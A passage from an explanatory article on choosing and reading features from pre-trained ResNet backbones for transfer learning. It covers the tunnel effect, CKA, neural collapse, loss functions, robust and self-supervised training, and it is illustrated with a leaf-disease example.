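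The number of source classes seemed to affect where the tunnel starts more than the number of images did. CINIC-10 has several times as many images as CIFAR-10 but the same number of classes, and in VGG-19 the tunnel started at the same layer for both. Results were less consistent for ResNet-34, where training on half of the classes moved the start from layer 17 to layer 9 for CINIC-10 but only from 31 to 30 for CIFAR-100.

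All of these networks were trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels with at most 100 classes. A standard ResNet-50 checkpoint was trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels in 1,000 classes, so it might have a much shorter tunnel or none.

### Larger images and more classes

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested this with 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. They objected to locating the tunnel by accuracy on the source task, since the harm it does is to other tasks. In one of their networks, accuracy on the source reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but accuracy on the target datasets had started to fall at layer 9. They measured the harm directly as

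r = 100 × a_p / a_m,

where a_p is the accuracy of a probe on the penultimate layer for some target dataset, and a_m is the accuracy at whichever layer is best for that dataset. If the best layer gives 80% and the penultimate layer 60%, then r is 75, and someone who uses the penultimate layer keeps three quarters of the accuracy available. Harun and colleagues called a tunnel strong if r was below 80 and negligible if it was at least 95. By that standard 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels and four had negligible ones.

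The table shows r averaged over eight target datasets for ResNets trained on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the ImageNet classes. Augmentation here means random crops and horizontal flips of the training images.

| Network | Image size | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32 × 32 | 41.3 | 71.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 224 × 224 | 80.8 | 88.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 32 × 32 | 38.5 | 68.6 |
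| ResNet-34 | 224 × 224 | 64.9 | 79.2 |

Large images and augmentation both help a lot. With small images and no augmentation, the loss for ResNet-18 is more than double that in the best setting. These conditions are the closest to those in which people first saw the effect.

Depth makes the tunnel worse in every row of the comparison. With large images and augmentation, ResNet-34 was more accurate on ImageNet-100 than the shallower network (83.1% against 81.7%), but its penultimate features gave lower average accuracy on the eight targets (51.1% against 53.4%). The difference on the targets is small and results varied widely between them, but it shows that higher accuracy on the source task doesn't guarantee better features at the end of the network.

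To separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images, the researchers trained an 11-layer plain network on 10,000 images at a time. r was 29.6 with 10 classes, 68.7 with 50 and 79.6 with 100. They then kept 100 classes and raised the number of images per class from 100 to 700, which left r almost unchanged at 77.2. Because r is a ratio, it can stay flat while accuracy rises. Accuracy on the targets did rise with more images, by about as much at the best layer as at the last one.

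Masarczyk and colleagues had attributed the tunnel mainly to networks being too large for their task. Harun and colleagues found that network size relative to the data had a minor effect compared with the number of classes, augmentation and image size. In their revised hypothesis, the extractor grows as the training data becomes more diverse, and takes up the whole network when the data is diverse enough.

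Harun and colleagues also disputed that tunnel layers do little for the task. The original study had trained VGG-19 on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other half, and found that swapping the tunnels from before and after the second round made no difference. Harun and colleagues repeated this with ResNet-18 and the two halves of ImageNet-100. When they joined the extractor from the first round to the tunnel from the second, accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 74.4% to 54.3% with large images. The late layers of that ResNet had clearly learned something specific to the classes and were not just passively compressing the extractor's output.

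### The tunnel in a downloaded ResNet-50

Harun and colleagues also probed eight networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, including the more accurate of the two PyTorch checkpoints for ResNet-50. Six kept at least 95% of their best accuracy at the penultimate layer, and the other two were both ResNet-50s. The PyTorch checkpoint kept 82% on average. The researchers call this a weak tunnel, but it is a medium one on their own scale.

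The average hides large differences between targets. The last column of the table is the accuracy at the penultimate layer divided by the share retained.

| Target task | Accuracy at penultimate layer (%) | Share of best accuracy retained (%) | Accuracy at best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | 97.3 | 99.8 | 97.5 |
| Breeds of cats and dogs (Oxford Pets) | 66.0 | 91.1 | 72.4 |
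| Bird species (CUB-200) | 45.7 | 73.9 | 61.8 |
| Flower species (Flowers-102) | 60.0 | 65.7 | 91.4 |
| Aircraft models (Aircrafts-100) | 17.2 | 37.3 | 46.2 |

The penultimate features are almost ideal for everyday objects but poor for aircraft, where using an earlier layer instead more than doubles the accuracy. ImageNet training does little to make a network preserve the details that distinguish one airliner from another.

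Some of the gap may come from how the probes were trained. The researchers used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for the probes on every layer of this network. The aircraft dataset has 6,667 training images, so at 512 images per step, 30 passes through them take only about 400 steps. A layer whose features have small values needs a probe with large weights, which take longer to reach. If the last layers had such features, longer training would have narrowed the gap.

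It is also unclear whether the ResNet design or the training recipe is responsible. This checkpoint was trained with heavy augmentation, including blending pairs of images. But the vision transformer and ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) that the researchers tested were also trained on blended images, and they retained about 96%. The other ResNet-50 was trained with SwAV, a quite different method that uses no labels, and it retained 86%. The same weakness in two ResNet-50s with different training suggests that the architecture is responsible, but two networks are limited evidence.

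The pathologist can check this on her own leaves with little extra work. Telling leaf diseases apart is probably more like telling flowers apart than recognising everyday objects. While she runs her 2,000 photographs through the frozen backbone, she can save each channel's average at the end of every stage. She can then train a small classifier on each stage's averages and compare the classifiers on photographs she has held back.

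### Measuring how similar two layers are

Two layers could reach the same probe accuracy with quite different features. Comparing the features directly is awkward because channel 17 in one network has no particular relation to channel 17 in another. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing how each layer arranges the same set of images. Two layers count as similar if they place the same images close together and the same images far apart, whatever the order of their channels.

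Their measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X hold the features of one layer, with a row for each image and a column for each feature, and let Y hold the features of the other layer for the same images. After subtracting the mean from every column, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result lies between 0 and 1.

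For example, suppose we have four photographs of leaves. Layer X has two features. One follows the lighting, with values 1, 1, −1, −1, and the other follows disease, with values 1, −1, 1, −1. Layer Y has only the disease feature. The dot products of Y's feature with the two features of X are 0 and 4, so ‖YᵀX‖² is 16. ‖XᵀX‖ is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66, and ‖YᵀY‖ is 4. CKA is therefore 16 / (5.66 × 4), or about 0.71.

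To check CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer plain network from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and less for the other established measures.

They then applied CKA to a 62-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The features after each addition resembled those after other additions, but features from inside the blocks did not show this similarity. Layers were also more alike within a stage than between stages. Both results fit the view that blocks in a stage make successive edits to one set of channels. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (July 2026) found that ResNet layers consistently changed function at the point where neighbouring layers differed most,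 but layers in plain networks did not always do so.

Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. Only the early layers were similar, as one would expect if early features are general. Untrained networks were much less similar, so the resemblance came from training and not just from the architecture.

### When one direction dominates

CKA gives far more weight to directions in which features vary a lot, so a high score is weaker evidence than it seems, and a low score can mislead too. In the leaf example, if the lighting feature in X becomes ten times as large, CKA between X and Y falls from 0.71 to 0.01, although a linear classifier can still read disease from X perfectly. CKA can also be high when only one layer has the useful feature. Suppose both layers have the enlarged lighting feature, and Y has an unrelated feature with values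 1, −1, −1, 1 in place of disease. CKA is then above 0.999, although X separates the diseased leaves from the healthy ones and Y does not.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many depths and widths. In the large ones, CKA showed a long run of layers with nearly the same representations, mostly in the last two stages. The researchers called this the block structure. It appeared when a network was large compared with its training set, and smaller networks also developed it when trained on less data.

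Nguyen and colleagues traced the block structure to the first principal component, the direction in which a layer's features vary most. In these layers, this component accounted for most of the variation, and each layer passed it on to the next. When the researchers removed it and recalculated CKA, the block structure nearly disappeared. The layers had looked almost identical largely because they shared this component.

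The similarity was at least partly real, since the researchers could delete some of these layers with little loss of accuracy on the source task. But a new task may depend on the weak directions, which CKA almost ignores. CKA is useful for seeing how a network is organised, but choosing a layer for a target task still requires a probe on that task.

The block structure also differed between networks, while layers outside it were often similar across networks of different sizes. Two ResNets with the same accuracy can therefore differ most in their later layers, which are the ones people usually take features from. On ImageNet, wide and deep ResNets of similar accuracy made different mistakes. The wide ones did slightly better on scenes and the deep ones on consumer goods.

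### Reading from earlier layers when the images change

The target tasks so far have had new classes, but features can also fail when the classes stay the same and the images change, as when a network trained on images of leaves in a laboratory is used on images of leaves in a field. A difference between the images a network is trained on and the images it is used on is called a distribution shift.

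Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested which layers' features work best under distribution shift. They froze publicly available networks and trained a linear classifier at several depths, using labelled examples of the shifted images. In ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the penultimate one by 16.8 percentage points on coloured handwritten digits, where the relation between image and label changes. The gain was 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100. On photographs of faces, accuracy for the group with the worst results rose by 6.3 points. The differences for vision transformers on the first three tests were smaller, at 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points.

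Earlier layers also helped when the classifiers were trained only on the original kind of image. The gain was about 7 points on the digits and 20 points on one set of face photographs. The researchers still used some shifted images to choose the layer, so a user with none would have to guess.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether the best layer moves earlier as the shift grows, but only in transformers, not ResNets. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues probed one vision transformer with 86 million weights on 11 datasets. They had no direct measure of shift, so they ranked the datasets by the network's accuracy after fine-tuning and treated low accuracy as a sign of a large shift, though it could also mean that a dataset is simply hard. The lower this accuracy was, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. When the researchers fine-tuned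 the whole network on each dataset, however, the last layer was the best again. This suggests that reading from earlier layers is mainly useful when the backbone stays frozen.

The larger of the two studies, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, controls the shift better. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with added noise, blur, snow or altered contrast, at three levels of severity. On average over 15 transformers, the best depth for a probe was earlier when the corruption was more severe, and its advantage over the last layer was larger.

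They also probed the 15 models on 18 datasets and found larger gains where the last layer had a higher error, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a probe that is already 99.6% accurate has almost nothing left to gain. The researchers also picked the best location using test accuracy, so the gains look larger than a user could expect. Across all the datasets, the last layer was still the best location most often, but an earlier layer was better often enough to be worth testing.

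In these transformers, a probe's position within a layer mattered more than the layer's depth. Each layer contains a small network that widens the features and then narrows them again, and probes usually worked best at the wide point. Probing the wide point of the last layer recovered 42% of the possible gain, while probing the layer's output, the usual place, recovered 32% with the best choice of depth. This is unlikely to carry over to ResNet-50, whose bottleneck blocks narrow the features before widening them, so a probe inside a block would have fewer features to work with.

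Uselis and Oh measured larger gains in ResNets, so depth plausibly matters at least as much in ResNets as in transformers. But their figures compare different datasets, not increasing strengths of a single shift, so the transformer results may not hold for ResNets.

### Combining several layers

A user can also join features from several depths. The channel averages from the four stages of ResNet-50 give 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,840 numbers for each photograph. For the pathologist's five classes, a linear head on all of them needs 19,205 weights, nearly twice as many as one on the penultimate features. With only 2,000 photographs, the extra weights could cause overfitting, so methods that join features usually select or weight them.

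Head2Toe (Evci and colleagues, 2022) uses the target task's labels to select features from throughout the network. According to Odonnat and colleagues, combining layers this way helped more when the target was further from the pre-training data. This is consistent with their own finding for single layers and with the tunnel results, where the penultimate features of ResNet-50 were good enough for everyday objects but not for aircraft.

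Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) select whole layers one at a time in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*. Their method fits a simple linear predictor to each layer on a small labelled sample and keeps the layer with the best score. It then removes the information in that layer from every other layer, and adds the layer whose remaining information best explains the errors that are left. It repeats this until it has a fixed number of layers. The method therefore picks a less accurate layer that adds new information over a more accurate but redundant one.

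Batra and colleagues report that the method consistently beat standard approaches on large pre-trained models, with a larger margin on deeper ones. When they applied it to CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, using a set of car photographs, it chose layers whose features varied fairly evenly in many directions. They take this as a sign that such layers transfer well. However, the method chooses layers by a score that is higher when features vary more evenly, so this result partly follows from the score itself.

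## How the original training shapes the features

A checkpoint's ImageNet accuracy is usually the only measure of quality the pathologist sees before she downloads it. Whether that accuracy indicates anything about the features depends mostly on how the checkpoint's makers trained it.

### Whether better ImageNet classifiers have better features

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 image classification datasets. The networks included ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers and members of four other convolutional families, and their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The datasets covered general objects, food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and scenes, with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. The researchers trained every network on ImageNet themselves, with the same settings. They then compared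 three approaches on each dataset: training a linear classifier on the network's frozen penultimate features, fine-tuning the whole network, and training the same architecture from scratch.

One percentage point means little at 50% accuracy and a lot at 99%. To average over datasets of different difficulty, they therefore converted each accuracy p into log odds,

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% doubles them.

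The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning. For networks trained from scratch, it was 0.55 overall. For these networks, the correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images, so an architecture that does well on ImageNet also does well elsewhere if it has enough data. On the seven smaller datasets it was 0.29, which is not statistically significant.

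Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, but only barely on cars and aircraft. Inception v4, the best network on both, reached 93.3% on cars with fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch, and 89.0% and 88.8% on aircraft. ImageNet has 12,455 car photographs and the target dataset only 8,144, so a lack of car photographs in ImageNet cannot explain the small gain. But ImageNet sorts its cars into ten broad classes such as "sports car", while the target task has 196 classes defined by make, model and year, so a network can learn the ImageNet labels without learning to distinguish two model years.

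Pre-training still saved time where it didn't improve accuracy. Kornblith, Shlens and Le counted the training steps that Inception v4 needed to reach 90% of its best odds of classifying an image correctly on each dataset. Fine-tuning took 1,151 steps on average and training from scratch took 19,531, about 17 times as many.

### Why less accurate public ResNets won

The correlation of 0.99 holds for networks that one team trained in the same way. In the same frozen test with public checkpoints, the correlation fell to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant. ResNet-152 was the best feature extractor among the public checkpoints, although its ImageNet accuracy of 76.8% was lower than that of NASNet-A Large (82.7%) and Inception-ResNet v2 (80.4%).

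The makers of the rival checkpoints had used more regularisation, meaning changes to training that are supposed to improve accuracy on new images, often at some cost in accuracy on the training images. Kornblith, Shlens and Le identified four settings in the Inception recipe that harmed frozen features:

- Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to, typically, about 90% and spreads the rest evenly over all the classes.
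- Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero at each training step.
- An auxiliary head is a second classifier that sits partway through the network during training.
- The recipe also left out the learned number by which batch normalisation multiplies each channel.

These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their effect on frozen features was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Trained without them, Inception-ResNet v2 had average log odds of 1.58 on the target datasets (about 83% accuracy), compared with 1.35 (about 79%) for the public ResNet-152. ResNet's early reputation as a good feature extractor is therefore due partly to its plain training recipe as well as its architecture.

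The four settings mattered much less after fine-tuning. Training time didn't explain the harm. Earlier checkpoints of the regularised Inception v4 models usually had better features than the final one, but on most datasets the best checkpoint trained without regularisation beat them all.

### Tightly packed classes

Label smoothing and dropout have little in common as procedures, so it is odd that both damage frozen features. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, found an effect that they share. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine versions of the loss, eight networks for each. The standard version is softmax cross-entropy,

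loss = −s_y + log Σ exp(s_k),

where s_k is the score for class k and y is the correct class. The others add a penalty, change the targets or rescale the scores. Sigmoid cross-entropy, for example, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

For each network they measured class separation,

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total.

Here d_within is the average cosine distance between the feature vectors of two images from the same class, and d_total is the average for any two images. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. R² is 0 if images of the same class are as spread out as images in general, and 1 if all feature vectors within each class point in the same direction.

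Suppose a network learns to tell apple leaves from cherry leaves, and half the leaves of each species are diseased. It has four features, for apple, cherry, healthy and diseased, and each leaf has a 1 for its species, a 1 for its condition and zeros elsewhere. Two leaves of the same species are at distance 0 if their condition matches and 0.5 if it doesn't, so d_within is 0.25. The average distance over all pairs is 0.5, so R² is 0.5. If training halves the values of the two condition features, R² rises to 0.8. If training removes those features, R² is 1 and the species are as distinct as they can be, but no classifier can use the remaining features to tell which leaves are diseased.

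The table shows results for six of the nine losses. The last four columns give the percentage accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen features.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | R² | Food | Scenes | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| With label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 62.0 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
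| With dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 61.2 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 55.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 39.9 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Of the nine losses compared, standard softmax had the lowest ImageNet accuracy and class separation, but the best frozen features for most tasks. The rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy across the nine was −0.93. Cosine softmax was 0.9 points more accurate than standard softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on cars.

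The results on Pets differed because the task overlaps with ImageNet. Of the 37 cat and dog breeds in Pets, 25 correspond directly to ImageNet classes, whereas none of the 196 car classes do. The researchers classified 71.2% of the pets correctly just by mapping an ImageNet network's predictions to breeds, compared with 4.0% for cars using the same method.

Packing each class tightly plausibly helps on the source task because fewer new images land among those of a neighbouring class. To test whether the features were better for ImageNet, the researchers discarded the original heads and trained new ones on 40,000 validation images. Features with more class separation did substantially better, and those from standard softmax did worst. The researchers describe the more separated features as overfitted to the source dataset's classes rather than to its individual images. More separation also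 helped somewhat on different kinds of pictures of the same classes. On sketches of ImageNet objects, standard softmax scored 21.8% and the best alternative 24.8%. But separation alone doesn't make a good classifier, since squared error produced by far the most separation and was hardly more accurate than softmax.

The nine losses differ in many ways, so varying one number within a single loss is a firmer test. Cosine softmax computes the cosine between an image's features and each class's weights, then divides it by a constant τ called the temperature. If the 999 wrong classes have equal scores, the correct class reaches a probability of 50% once its cosine exceeds theirs by about 6.9τ. That lead is 0.07 at τ = 0.01 and 0.55 at τ = 0.08. Training at a high temperature therefore keeps pulling an image's features towards the direction of its class's weights long after the network has begun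 to classify the image correctly.

Raising τ from 0.01 to 0.04 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% and class separation from 0.236 to 0.562, but accuracy on cars with the network frozen fell from 62.9% to 45.1%. When τ was raised further, class separation kept rising and ImageNet accuracy stayed flat, but the features became less useful for cars, with accuracy falling to 25.7% at τ = 0.08.

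The damage is confined to the end of the network. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues compared layers with CKA and found that networks trained with different losses were similar until about the thirteenth of the 16 blocks, where stage 3 ends. Fine-tuning changes these late layers most, which probably explains why it nearly erased the differences in accuracy. Average accuracy after fine-tuning was 86.2% for standard softmax and between 85.1% and 86.4% for the other losses. If features from a heavily regularised checkpoint have to stay frozen, it might be better to take them from stage 3.

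### Neural collapse and attempts to control it

Neural collapse is the extreme form of this packing. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list four properties that define it:

1. All examples of a class have nearly the same features.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine between any two of them is −1/(K − 1).
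3. The classifier's weights for each class point in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The classifier in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest.

R² would be 1 under full collapse, but it is only 0.349 for a ResNet-50 trained with standard softmax. Collapse sets in after a network stops making errors on its training images, and these networks still misclassified about 6% of theirs. In theory, they would collapse further if they were trained to the optimum. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) shows that a collapsed solution has the lowest possible value of the training objective. A checkpoint can therefore be a good backbone partly because its training stopped before reaching that optimum.

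Collapse makes images that belong to none of the known classes easier to spot, because each known class occupies a small region. The pathologist might want this so that her program can flag a disease that was not in its training data instead of assigning it to one of five classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan found that the more collapsed layers of a network were better at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at classifying them into new classes, so they tried to handle the two tasks in separate layers.

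Their network has a backbone followed by two extra layers, called a projector, and then the classifier. The researchers fix the projector's weights in the arrangement that collapse produces. In the backbone they do the opposite, by adding a term to the loss that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch:

penalty = −(1/N) Σ log(distance from image n to its nearest neighbour).

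This penalty grows without limit as the features of two images approach each other, which prevents complete collapse. The backbone also uses group normalisation instead of batch normalisation, computing averages over groups of channels within one image, and its convolution weights are rescaled.

The networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets. With ResNet-18, frozen backbone features had an average error of 47.7% on the new tasks, compared with 63.1% for projector features. Projector features were better for detecting unfamiliar images, but still far from reliable. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, 69.7% of unfamiliar ones also passed with projector features, compared with 86.2% with backbone features.

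The gain in transfer was smaller when measured against an ordinary network. ResNet-18's error fell from 49.4% to 47.7%, and that of VGG17, a network without residual connections, fell from 49.5% to 41.9%. Much of the VGG17 gain seems to come from changing the normalisation. When the researchers kept batch normalisation but used the rest of their method, the error was 52.0%, higher than the ordinary network's. They suggest that the problem with batch normalisation is that it depends on statistics from the source images, which the standard ResNet-50 checkpoints also carry.

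Collapse is harmful only in some directions. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes earlier findings that pre-trained models transfer better when the target classes are already compact in their features. It argues that, for networks trained without labels, the features need to be compact only along the directions that separate those classes. In the leaf example, disease is easier to diagnose if all diseased leaves look alike along the disease feature, however much apple and cherry leaves differ along the others. Supervised training on species, by contrast, compresses the disease direction, which the new task needs.

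### Training against small changes to the image

A network's accuracy on ImageNet can also fall while its features get better for some tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested networks that had learned to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to make a network fail. For every training image, this method first searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image:

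minimise over the weights: average of max loss(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε limits the size of the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then ε = 3 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph shifts each colour value by about 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The search took three extra steps for each batch, so training takes several times as much computation.

The researchers trained ResNets at nine levels of ε. In their main comparison, which uses the best architecture and ε for each dataset, robust networks match or beat standard ones on all 12 target datasets. The results for ResNet-50 alone are less uniform. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with frozen features for the four target tasks.

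| ε | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Aircraft | Birds | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.8 | 79.6 | 37.3 | 48.4 | 90.9 |
| 0.25 | 74.1 | 89.3 | 41.6 | 48.7 | 90.5 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 92.9 | 41.8 | 45.4 | 87.8 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 94.8 | 39.3 | 37.1 | 82.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the most robust network in the table gained 15 points although it had lost 13 on ImageNet. The gain on CIFAR-100 was even larger, from 57.9% to 79.4%. Accuracy on Aircraft rose about four points at moderate levels of robustness. For birds, pets, food, flowers and scenes, the best robust ResNet-50 was within a point of the standard one, and gains that small could easily come from picking the best of nine networks. Strong robustness made the features much worse for these tasks.

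CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so users have to enlarge them about sevenfold for a ResNet-50. Salman and colleagues suspected that this explained the large gains, because enlarged images lack the fine detail that robust features capture poorly. To test this, they shrank the images in all the other datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Robust features then outperformed standard ones by a wide margin on almost every dataset. With ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 54.0% with standard features to 70.2% with robust ones on pets, and from 66.7% to 78.3% on flowers. This supports their explanation and suggests that robust checkpoints are useful mainly for tasks with small or blurred images, and poorly suited to tasks that depend on fine detail, such as identifying a leaf disease by its speckling.

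With fine-tuning, the best robust ResNet-50 scored about one point higher than the standard one on CIFAR-10 and two points higher on CIFAR-100. On most other datasets the difference was below one point. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer did not hold when robustness varied, but it did hold when the researchers fixed ε at 3 and compared six other architectures. Accuracy and robustness therefore appear to affect the features separately.

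### Training without labels

One way to keep features from becoming too specific to the ImageNet classes is to train without the class labels. Self-supervised methods do this by deriving the training task from the images themselves. Contrastive methods train the network to produce similar features for different views of one photograph and dissimilar features for different photographs. Clustering methods such as DeepCluster-v2 group images by their current features and train the network to predict the groups. In BYOL, the network learns to predict the features that a slowly changing copy of itself computes from another version of the same photograph.

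In *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020) compared 13 downloaded self-supervised ResNet-50 checkpoints with PyTorch's supervised one. All 14 networks were trained on ImageNet-1k images, but only the supervised one used the labels. The researchers trained linear classifiers on frozen features and also fine-tuned the networks. In a third test, they gave each network 20 labelled images for each of five classes, averaged the features of each class, and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the supervised network and two of the strongest self-supervised ones. Its averages cover 11 datasets.

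| Test | Supervised | DeepCluster-v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, average | 73.8 | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Linear classifier, aircraft | 43.6 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| Linear classifier, pets | 91.5 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Fine-tuned, average | 84.6 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| 20 images per class, aircraft | 68.9 | 54.7 | 62.7 |
| 20 images per class, crop diseases | 93.1 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| 20 images per class, satellite images | 88.4 | 92.0 | 89.6 |

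With linear classifiers, the best self-supervised checkpoint beat the supervised one on every dataset except pets, the dataset that shares most of its classes with ImageNet. The advantage was largest for cars and aircraft, where ImageNet labels are least informative. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap, as it did the gaps between loss functions.

The two aircraft rows seem to contradict each other, because the supervised features were far behind with plenty of labelled images but far ahead with 20 per class. The type of classifier may explain part of this. A linear classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant features, but a method that measures distance to a class average counts every feature. Supervised training has already removed much of the variation that doesn't help to identify objects, so distances in its features are more meaningful for photographs like those in ImageNet. On crop diseases,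 satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays, which are less like ImageNet, the best self-supervised checkpoints did better than the supervised features even with 20 images per class.

The results for crop diseases are the most relevant to the pathologist, and they favour DeepCluster-v2 by 3.5 points. When Ericsson and colleagues reconstructed images from each network's features, the colours were less accurate for the self-supervised networks. Most of these methods distort colours at random during training, which apparently makes the networks less sensitive to colour. The loss was evidently not severe enough to spoil the results on crop diseases, even though colour helps distinguish brown spots from a green leaf.

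The checkpoints compared differed in training length and augmentation as well as in training signal, and some of the advantage may come from those differences. No single method was best on every task. On skin lesions the best was MoCo-v1, an early contrastive method with only 60.6% linear accuracy on ImageNet, and for that task ImageNet accuracy did not correlate with transfer.

### More images, more classes and larger ResNets

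A different way to keep features from specialising in 1,000 classes is to train on many more. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes ResNets trained on three source datasets:

| Model | Source dataset | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | 1,000 |
| BiT-M | ImageNet-21k | 14.2 million | about 21,000 |
| BiT-L | JFT-300M | about 300 million | 18,291 |

JFT-300M has about 234 times as many images as ImageNet-1k, but its labels come from an automatic system and about 20% of them are wrong. The largest network, ResNet-152x4, has 152 layers and four times the usual number of channels. The team removed from JFT-300M every image that also appears in the test set of a target task, so that the network would not be tested on images it had trained on.

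According to Salman and colleagues, pre-training on this scale improved transfer over ImageNet on several tasks. This agrees with the earlier finding that features stay useful deeper into a network when the source has more classes. A larger set of classes is also more likely to include a target class or something close to it. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues expected that richer labels might ease the conflict between source accuracy and transfer, and that shared classes would make tight packing an advantage.

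BiT also changed the architecture. It replaces batch normalisation with group normalisation and standardises the convolution weights. According to *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), these changes help transfer when the batch size varies. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan later made the same two changes in their backbones, and in VGG17 the changes accounted for ten points of transfer error. If a BiT checkpoint beats the standard ResNet-50, the reason may therefore be the data, the network size or the normalisation. Comparing BiT-S with BiT-M at the same network size isolates the effect of the data, and is also the more practical comparison because ImageNet-21k is public.

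### Newer recipes for the same ResNet-50

The newer of PyTorch's two ResNet-50 checkpoints scores nearly five points higher on ImageNet because of a better training recipe. Such recipes combine longer training, heavier augmentation and changes to the loss or its targets. These components don't all affect the features in the same way.

Augmentation looks fairly harmless to transfer. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen distortions of the training images. With standard softmax, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.7%, while class separation barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.353. Augmentation also improved accuracy further when added to a better loss, whereas combining two regularisers or losses gave no extra gain. With sigmoid loss, AutoAugment, longer training and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, accuracy reached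 79.1%. The augmentation in that recipe probably does little harm to transfer, but the sigmoid loss packs the classes more tightly.

PyTorch's newer training recipe uses both blended images and label smoothing. The label smoothing alone should make the resulting checkpoint's frozen features somewhat worse for unrelated tasks. Results from separate studies suggest this, and the gap between the older and newer checkpoints looks enormous. The older checkpoint's figures come from Ericsson and colleagues, who published before the newer checkpoint existed. The newer checkpoint's figures are the penultimate-layer results from Harun, Lee and colleagues' work on the tunnel effect.

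| Target task | Older checkpoint (%) | Newer checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 43.6 | 17.2 |
| Flower species | 89.9 | 60.0 |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 91.5 | 66.0 |

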